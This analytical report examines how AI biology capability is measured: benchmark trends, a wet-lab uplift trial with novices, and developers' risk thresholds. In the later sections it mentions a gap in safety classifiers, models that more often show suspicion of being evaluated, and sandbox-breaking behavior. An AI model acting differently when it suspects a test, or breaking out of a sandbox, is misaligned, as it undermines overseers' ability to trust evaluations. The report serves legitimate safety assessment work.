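Those figures don't show whether capability rose steadily or in steps. Depending on when in 2022 and 2025 the first and last models came out, progress after early 2024 could have been anywhere from slightly slower than before to three times as fast. Skills also improved unevenly. By 2025, the best systems scored almost 90% above experts at troubleshooting. By then, models could also find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they still struggled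 to complete the design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

UK AISI had listed no later trends report on biology by the end of October 2026. One of its more recent findings is that limits on how much computing power an agent can use affect how fast the frontier appears to move, which matters for anyone extending these series with agentic tests. If newer models make better use of extra computing power, a fixed limit will hide some of their progress, and raising it midway through a series will look like a step in capability.

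### Does biology follow the general acceleration?

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that general capability began improving faster in April 2024. The best score on its index then rose by roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. If biological capability followed the same path, scores on biology tests should also have started rising faster at about the same time.

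Most of the public biology data can't test this. The VCT series in the table starts in May 2024, after the proposed break. Justen's study covers the right period but gives only one ratio for all of it, which cannot show when the pace changed. AISI's biology scores also cover that period, but they are compatible both with no acceleration and with one larger than Epoch AI's.

Cai said in December 2025 that trends in other domains seemed to line up with those in biology. That is reasonable to expect, since general ability accounts for much of the variation between models. But any two measures that rise over time will be closely correlated, even if one rises steadily and the other in steps. It is more useful to compare their departures from trend, to see whether biological capability surges or stalls when general capability does.

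After spring 2025, progress on the VCT does seem to depart from the general pattern by slowing down. Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro the following spring, about 16 points a year, with no sign of a slowdown, while the VCT's pace fell by at least half. Refusals don't explain GPT-5.5's score, because SecureBio recorded none on that test. Errors in the answer key may have lowered the highest achievable score, or image questions may be holding the models back. Since other biology scores continued to rise, the VCT slowdown is weak evidence of a slowdown in biology as a whole.

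There is also little evidence that biological capability has advanced faster than the general trend. Teran found "steady, incremental progress" in biological AI tools up to the start of April 2026, then added a section on "step-changes" after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. The biological evidence in that section is mixed. GPT-5.5 improved on two data-analysis tests. On a new Anthropic test, Mythos Preview solved 30% of the problems that a panel of experts couldn't solve, but Teran gives no score for an earlier model, so the result can't show whether capability rose in a step. The most striking advance was in cybersecurity, which Teran treats as distinct from biology.

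A model built for biology would be more likely to depart from the general trend. OpenAI released one, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026. It outperformed the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of eleven LABBench2 tasks, with the largest gains in designing reagents for molecular cloning. That looks like an advance in particular skills, which a single index could easily miss.

A proper comparison would require about two dozen comparable releases and little scatter. Suppose progress on a biology index sped up from 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, and evaluators had six evenly spaced releases from the year before and six from the year after. With a scatter of 1.5 points, a test for a change of slope at that date would detect the change only about half the time. Twelve releases in each year would raise that to nearly 90%. With a scatter of 3 points, which is more realistic for an index built on a few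 small tests, even twelve releases in each year would reveal the change only about a third of the time. SecureBio's dashboard covers more than three years of models tested in the same way, so it may already contain enough results to run the test, but SecureBio would first need to separate refusals from wrong answers.

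## Do higher scores mean that people can do more in a laboratory?

Between May 2024 and June 2026, the best published score on the VCT rose from 19% to 54%. To find out whether people can do more in a laboratory as a result, researchers have to compare people working there with and without AI models. The one large trial of this kind used models from mid-2025. It found no significant difference in how many novices completed the work, but so few completed it that AI could still have doubled their chances.

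### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit participants with a given level of experience and randomly divide them into two groups, only one of which gets an AI model. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the researchers count each group's successes. If participants chose their own group, the people who wanted AI might also be better at following technical instructions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured.

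The control group normally has internet access, so the trial measures what AI adds to a search engine. Researchers often report the result as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. "Risk" here just means the probability of the outcome. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate.

Researchers also choose a primary outcome before they see any results, so they can't pick the most impressive one afterwards. The people who judge the results should be blinded, meaning they don't know which group each participant belongs to. Participants can't be blinded because they know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try.

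### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants were novices, most of them undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. After everyone had received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, an independent statistician assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the control group. Participants then had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

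Participants worked alone and received goals but no protocols. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked the control group's access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups could read online forums but not post on them, so nobody could ask an expert for help.

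The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production) formed the core sequence, and the primary outcome was completing all three. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before the blinded assessors measured them. The researchers lowered the threshold for virus production after the participants had finished, but they still didn't know who belonged to which group, so they couldn't have used the change to favour either one.

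| Task | Successes with AI (of 77) | Successes with internet only (of 76) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 |

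None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference. But Hong and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so the cell culture result is suggestive at best.

The AI group also got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group at 21 of them, all but the final step of DNA assembly. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that is ahead at one step will usually still be ahead at the next.

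### What four successes against five can show

The uncertainty in a risk ratio depends mostly on the number of successes. For the core sequence, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{77} + \frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{76}} \approx 0.65$$

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 1/4 and 1/5 terms, which reflect the four successes with AI and the five without. On the ordinary scale, the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 2.8, which is the observed ratio divided and multiplied by about 3.6. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

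Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the AI group and one fewer in the control group had finished, the totals would have been six and four, and the risk ratio would have been about 1.5.

The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect with 90% power. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

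Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. For the whole core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

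This analysis is more precise because it draws on 279 successes instead of nine. But 217 of those came from handling liquids and cell culture, so it provides much less direct evidence about the harder tasks. The researchers also chose the method after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned analysis. A modest benefit seems most likely, though there may be none, and a tripling looks unlikely.

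### Why novices gained more on a computer

The Scale AI and SecureBio study by Zhang and colleagues gave novices many of the same models as the Active Site trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Model generation therefore can't explain the contrast between the two studies. Refusals can't explain it either, since almost 90% of participants in the computer study reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

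Zhang and colleagues recruited ten people from non-scientific backgrounds to answer written questions, alternating between AI and internet only so that each person served as their own control. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and agentic tasks either with AI or with internet only. Collecting many answers from each of the ten people made that comparison precise, but ten people are a small sample of novices.

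On a written test, participants only have to recognise a correct answer from the model and submit it, but in a laboratory they still have to carry out the model's instructions. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas the novices in the laboratory had to work out for themselves what to ask.

The outcomes differed too. The computer study counted each answer separately, while the Active Site trial's primary outcome required success at three tasks. Only 12 people in the AI group assembled the DNA, so at most 12 could have completed all three tasks, however much AI helped with cell culture.

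Risk ratios make the contrast between the computer study and the Active Site trial look larger than percentage points do. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports that accuracy in the computer study rose from about 5% to 17%, a gain of 12 points, and five out of six answers were still wrong. (Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4 rather than 4.16.) In the Active Site trial, success at cell culture rose by almost 14 points, but the ratio was only 1.25 because more than half of the control group also succeeded. The studies still differ in percentage points on the core sequence, where the trial's interval for the difference, −9.9 to 6.9 points, excludes a gain of 12.

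The time allowed probably matters as well. Participants in the computer study had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, which is little time for a novice with a search engine to learn virology. In the laboratory, the control group had eight weeks to catch up. The median time to succeed at cell culture was 31 days with AI and 45 days without it, so the advantage for AI would probably have been larger if the trial had stopped after five weeks instead of eight. A longer trial might have let the control group close more of the gap, or let more people in both groups finish the core sequence.

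### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Some people took the Active Site result as confirmation that the need for hands-on, tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Others thought that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. The trial's records make it possible to test these explanations against each other, at least for DNA assembly. In that task, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 DNA fragments and find a suitable method of joining them. They could do both on a computer before starting the hands-on work.

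In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so most appeared to have failed at the laboratory work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were correct. The researchers then checked the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their final attempt.

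| AI group, DNA assembly | Participants |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the correct fragments in their final attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Thirty-one of the 60 people who requested materials therefore had a plan that could not have worked, so their final attempt would have failed whatever their manual skill. Of the other 29, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied.

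The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". If all 60 people had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the control group. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful at the bench.

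The AI's wrong advice better explains why it failed to help than why the task was hard. Only 14 of the 76 people in the control group succeeded, and they had no AI advice. Hands-on skill also remained an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still didn't complete the task. Hands-on skill may have mattered even more in virus production, where success was about as rare.

Some laboratory skills are a bigger barrier to novices than others. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, estimates that a novice can learn manual techniques such as pipetting within days under supervision, or within weeks alone, but that diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. These estimates are based on the experience of SecureBio's own scientists. Mak also worked on the transcript analysis, so the two pieces are not independent.

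The Active Site results do support the optimistic half of that estimate. Without AI or a teacher, 78% of the control group learned to handle small volumes of liquid to the required standard, and 55% succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues had thought that people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so novices may have learned some of these skills by watching other people.

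Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of failing cells might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that poor use wasn't the problem, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. If so, a new trial would probably show more uplift in DNA assembly. But only a trial with people can measure how much the models' better advice improves laboratory work.

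### How many participants it takes to detect a doubling

Suppose that 5% of novices complete a sequence of tasks without AI, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 10%. At the usual two-sided 5% level, the number of participants needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

The trial would need about 860 people in total, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited. With a one-sided test like Active Site's, which can detect only a benefit, it would need about 680.

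The table applies the same formula to other effects. The formula is only approximate when successes are rare, and an exact test would need somewhat more people.

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Participants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 20% | 72 |
| 5% | 25% | 46 |
| 25% | 50% | 55 |

A trial the size of Active Site's could therefore detect a very large effect. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold uplift. Detecting a fivefold increase in the completion rate, from 5% to 25%, would take fewer than 50 people per group, so another trial of the same size would probably find it. The trial would be more likely to miss a doubling.

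The last row shows that detecting a doubling of the success rate takes about an eighth as many participants when the starting rate is 25% as when it is 5%. Researchers can get closer to 25% by giving people more time, choosing participants with some experience, or measuring intermediate steps. But each choice changes what the study measures. As Active Site says of its own results, success at individual steps is a less direct measure of whether someone could complete the whole task.

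### Comparing one generation with the next

By the time researchers publish a trial, the models it used are usually out of date. Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial, is a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) says that the work took more than a year for a team of four. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The results appeared six months after the last session, and the transcript analysis nearly nine months after that.

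The AI group also used more than one generation of models. Participants could switch between companies' models at will, and they gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The result is an estimate for a changing collection of models and can't be attributed to any one of them. This makes the trial more realistic, since people outside a laboratory also switch to new models, but less useful as a baseline for judging GPT-5's successor.

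Even two large trials with identical designs would be a poor way to compare model generations. Suppose researchers ran one trial for each generation, with 430 people per group and completion rates of about 5% without the model and 10% with it. The uplift in each trial would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between the two uplifts would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. For researchers to detect that difference reliably, the newer model's uplift would have to exceed the older one's by about 7 points. That is more than the 5-point uplift that each trial could detect on its own.

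The designs would also differ. A later trial might recruit more experienced people, allow ten weeks instead of eight, or set a different standard for success. The internet-only condition will also change as websites add AI-written material and participants arrive with more practice using chatbots. Reusing Active Site's control group to save money would mix the effects of these changes with the effect of the new model.

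A better design would put both generations in the same trial, with one group for each and a third with internet only. METR says that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. But detecting an increase from 10% with the old model to 15% with the new one would take about 680 people in each group, and the old model would have to remain available for the whole trial.

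Money may not be the main obstacle to running more trials, since METR considers people who can run them scarcer than funds. It puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for building the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But each trial needs new participants, while evaluators can rerun a benchmark on every new model. METR proposes trials about twice a year, with benchmarks covering the models released in between. Each trial would help show how much a given rise in scores increases laboratory success. One trial can't establish that relationship, so nobody yet knows how much difference ten more points on the VCT would make in the laboratory.

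No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with models released in 2026 or measured what AI adds to experts' laboratory work. The closest is Anthropic's trial with Mythos Preview, which used a newer model and more experienced people but had biologists write a virology protocol rather than do laboratory work. Active Site plans to repeat its trial and thinks the method could be extended to people with more training, such as doctoral students.

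Trials with experts may matter more for some threats, but METR expects them to be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and the research needs closer oversight. Researchers would also have to define success for work that nobody has done before, whereas Active Site could check its samples against known standards.

Until there are more trials, evaluators can give each new model the questions that novices asked in the 2025 trial and check whether its advice would have led to a workable plan. This is quick and cheap, and it tests models on the vague questions that beginners ask. It works best for the first question in a conversation, because a better answer would have changed what the participant asked next.

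A benchmark can cover the same planning stage with more tasks. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan DNA assembly and related work, and runs their plans through a simulator. According to the paper, the benchmark does not directly measure whether models improve results at the bench, because a simulator can't capture all the variation in materials and handling. If a new model did much better on such a test, evaluators could expect fewer people to start with the wrong fragments. But laboratory success may not rise as much, since 17 of the participants had a workable plan and still failed.

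## How do developers and governments decide that a new model has crossed a threshold?

Developers have to choose safeguards by release day, long before anyone could finish a laboratory trial of the new model. They compare test results and expert opinions with thresholds they wrote themselves, so the exact wording matters. In 2026 Anthropic concluded that its most capable models had not reached its threshold for novel weapons, but those models might well have reached the version of the threshold it replaced in May.

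### What the thresholds say

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rates "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide, that enables them to create known threats. It rates "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

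Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons, CB-1, and one for novel weapons, CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines CB-2 as the ability to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the Critical Capability Level if its help to actors with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". In April 2026 the company added a lower Tracked Capability Level for attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

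| Developer and level | Whom the model helps | What its help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one if the model works alone | A highly dangerous novel threat, or the full cycle without human intervention |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
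| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Designing and deploying a novel weapon from start to finish |
| Google DeepMind, Tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | A material risk of attacks with significant harm |
| Google DeepMind, Critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

None of these definitions contains a number, so someone has to judge what "meaningful" or "material" means. To assess how much a model helps, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, small gains add up over successive models until one crosses the threshold. If a developer compared each model with whatever was already public, a series of small improvements might never cross it.

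### What sets off a fresh assessment

OpenAI's framework calls for an assessment of every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability and significant changes in how people can use an existing model.

Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version needs another if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and the company believes this could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. Staff compare each later version with the last fully assessed one so that small gains don't add up unnoticed. If five updates each add two points to a score, the fifth is only two points above the fourth but ten points above the last fully assessed version.

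This check relies on general benchmarks, along with facts such as the model's size and origin. It would probably catch a broad jump in capability but could miss a model that had improved only in virology. Google DeepMind may add quick biology tests at this stage, though the framework does not require them. The company also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level, which should give it warning that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

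Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months. The August report disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, which a system card would not have covered until release. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic has to discuss how a "significantly more capable" model changes the last Risk Report. For models that do not advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip demanding work such as uplift trials. This saves effort, but it means that less demanding tests help decide whether Anthropic runs the better ones.

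### Failing to rule danger out

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it rated the system High as a precaution and switched on the safeguards that go with that rating.

When trial results are inconclusive, the decision can depend on whether a developer requires proof that a model is dangerous or proof that it is safe. Suppose the developer's threshold is a doubling of novices' success in the laboratory. The whole confidence interval for the risk ratio has to lie above 2 to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and below 2 to show that it has not. In the Active Site trial, the interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which shows neither. A developer that requires proof of danger would treat those models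 as below the threshold, while one that requires proof of safety would apply the safeguards.

Developers have mostly been cautious about thresholds for known weapons. OpenAI says it is "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models of summer 2026 as High in biology and chemistry, and it said the same of the updated versions in August. Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and treats its recent models as if they do.

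Once a developer has applied such a rating, the rating no longer helps to detect a jump, because a successor would be rated High whether it was slightly better or twice as good. The rating could change again only at the thresholds for novel weapons, where there is much less evidence.

For CB-2, Anthropic comes closer to requiring proof that a model has crossed the threshold, because it cites the model's observed weaknesses as evidence that it has not. gentic.news objects that gaps in measurement then bias the decision towards "not crossed", and recommends intermediate warning levels, which are similar to Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. The objection has merit, although Anthropic did tighten safeguards on its strongest models without declaring CB-2 crossed.

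In cybersecurity, one of OpenAI's conditions for a Critical rating is that a model can find and develop working exploits for many well-defended real systems without human help. Evaluators can check whether an exploit works, but they cannot safely test whether a novel biological weapon does.

### The evidence behind Anthropic's verdicts

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and treated it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capability. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5 in July, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Opus 5.5 later that month, which it judged to differ only modestly from Mythos 5.1.

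The Mythos 5.1 card sets out this evidence in detail. For each automated test, Anthropic had defined a result that it would consider notable.

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| VCT | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
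| RNA prediction and design | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Passed on both |
| Predicting whether altered gene-therapy viruses assemble | Reasoning alone beats a standard protein model | Passed |

Some of these marks are too low to distinguish one generation of models from the next. OpenAI's o1, for example, had passed the VCT mark by December 2024. VCT scores also depend on the test software. Mythos 5 scored higher than Opus 5 in Anthropic's updated version (0.59 to 0.55) but lower in the older one (0.56 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. It also plans to drop the screening test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically.

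The RNA task, the Dyno Therapeutics test also given to Mythos Preview, is harder to dismiss. On prediction, Mythos 5.1's average was above the 90th percentile of the human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best participant. Anthropic had found that its usual measures no longer separated recent models well, so it added the median quality of all the designs and the accuracy on the top 5% of sequences. It kept the original measures for the formal marks, so the new measures cannot explain a pass. The model had two hours of tool time and a million tokens, and it might have done better with more.

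Anthropic considers these tests necessary but not sufficient, and it bases its CB-2 verdict mainly on what experts saw when they used the model. The experts rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

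With so few raters, one more chemist could have changed the result. The scale is also coarse, so the ratings would not show it if Mythos 5.1 had moved a typical expert's opinion from the bottom of a 2 to the top of a 2.

Another exercise came closer to testing whether a model can substitute for specialists. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, paired five biologists with doctorates with language-model experts and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imagined crop disease. Two of the five teams included a plant-disease specialist. These teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

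This is the best evidence in the card for a CB-2 crossing, because it suggests that generalists with a model can nearly match specialists. But it is still weak, because there were only five teams, no team worked without the model, and the specialists were not among the world's leading ones. The specialists also spotted a technical tradeoff that the model had missed.

Against a crossing, Anthropic lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying:

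- The model rarely produces ideas that reviewers consider new, and it tends to return to the same design however people prompt it.
- It accepts the user's framing, gives optimistic plans and misses how errors compound over a long project.
- It almost never invents citations now, but it sometimes misstates what the cited work found.
- It gives unhedged estimates and makes plans that ignore stated limits on space and staff.

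The first two failures had already counted against Mythos 5, and the new round of testing revealed the other two. Better prompts and software reduce some of these failures, but Anthropic found that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. Evaluators can look for these specific failures in the next generation of models, though Anthropic has not said how much improvement would be enough.

Participants generally used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic suspects showed these weaknesses more strongly than the final model. If so, the test would understate the final model's capability and favour a finding of "not crossed". Anthropic saw similar failures in the final model, but says the difference modestly reduces its confidence in the verdict.

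Anthropic also checks whether its models are above the trend, but it uses the result to judge their ability to automate AI research. On its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos 5.1 scores about 162 (interval 158 to 169), which is roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview. The biology verdict relies on comparisons with Mythos 5 and Opus 5, which can support "modest gains" but provide little evidence about whether those gains were larger than expected.

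### When the risk rating changes but the model does not

In April 2026, Anthropic described the catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview involving known weapons as "very low but not negligible", according to *CB Threat Models*. By September it described the risk as low, one step higher. A reader could take the change as a sign of a more dangerous model.

The main reason seems to have been a failure of safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, links the change to an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. According to a summary carried by Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic says it fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but worries that similar gaps could exist elsewhere. Because risk ratings combine capability with safeguards, they can rise without any gain in capability,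 or stay the same despite a jump in capability if safeguards also improve.

Anthropic also changed the safeguards in its next release, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the protection is equally robust. Opus 5 answers the biology requests that Fable blocks, so the looser filter alone could change Fable's test scores, as the August update could for Fable 5.

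Suspicions of being under evaluation also appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. That uncertainty is a particular problem for a verdict based on observed weaknesses.

### The rewritten threshold

Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" threat actors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the August Risk Report uses the newer phrase "functionally substitute" and includes an acknowledgment that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors. Under the old wording, that acknowledgment would come very close to conceding that the models had crossed the threshold.

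The change appeared in May 2026, in a revised policy and in the card for Claude Opus 4.8. In his post *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and accused Anthropic of weakening its policy. He pointed out that Anthropic calls the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the card. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he objected that the new wording excludes every route to a novel weapon except replacing scarce experts.

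Anthropic's answer is in the definition, which names scarce expertise as the main barrier at present. If that is right, a model that only saves a capable team some time adds much less danger than one that replaces an expert the team cannot recruit. The company also restricted dual-use research biology more tightly on Mythos 5 and 5.1 than on weaker models, despite its verdict. This is a fair defence of the safeguards, but Mowshowitz is right that the definition became harder to meet. A model could help a team in many ways that the new definition does not cover, such as speeding up each round of experiments.

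The change also means that verdicts from before and after it can't be compared directly, because "not crossed" for a model of early 2026 and "not crossed" for Mythos 5 are judgments against different wordings. Anthropic could fix this by judging at least one generation against both wordings, as evaluators do when they replace a test.

### GPT-6.2 and the missing thresholds

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 also relies on a few experts. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, cites several new biology evaluations, including Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench, which tests whether a model can invent methods in computational biology. The research group Sequitur also tested how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could run by itself. The project used harmless organisms and would have taken weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate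 the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance.

This bears directly on the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that concerns a model working without people. OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for a worrying result, so the next generation's score will show whether the model has improved, but not whether the score should cause alarm. If OpenAI sets a threshold after seeing the result, it could be accused of choosing one to fit. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few people have.

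In another exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for novel threats from a version of the model without its usual restrictions. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. Anthropic's reviewers had reported a similar weakness in Mythos 5.1, which makes the finding more credible. But OpenAI told its experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might. The Critical threshold concerns what an expert could do with the model, and an expert would prompt it far more skilfully.

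Google DeepMind publishes separate reports that assess its models against its framework. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company says it continues to look for more scenarios in which its models could plausibly give meaningful uplift. That is sensible, but results for a new scenario can't be compared across generations unless the company also tests its older models on it.

### How often is an alarm right?

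Suppose that one release in ten is a true step change. A test raises an alarm for 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 releases, 100 are step changes, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 ordinary releases. The chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 90} \approx 47\%$$

Although the test is good, false alarms outnumber true ones because ordinary releases are much more common than step changes. If only one release in 50 were a step change, about 14% of alarms would be correct. Nobody knows how often releases are step changes in biological capability.

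Now add a second test that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first.

| Result | Step changes (of 100) | Ordinary releases (of 900) | Chance of a step change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests raise an alarm | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Only one does | 32 | 162 | 16% |
| Neither does | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |

Two alarms are much stronger evidence than one, but a developer that waits for both will miss 36 of the 100 step changes instead of 20.

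Whether to wait depends on the cost of each error. If a missed step change is nine times as costly as a false alarm, a developer should act whenever the chance of a step change exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1 + 9} = 10\%$$

Under that rule, one alarm out of two is enough, even though such an alarm will be wrong about five times in six. A precautionary rating can therefore be right even when the model probably has not crossed the threshold. The developer can loosen the safeguards later, after further tests.

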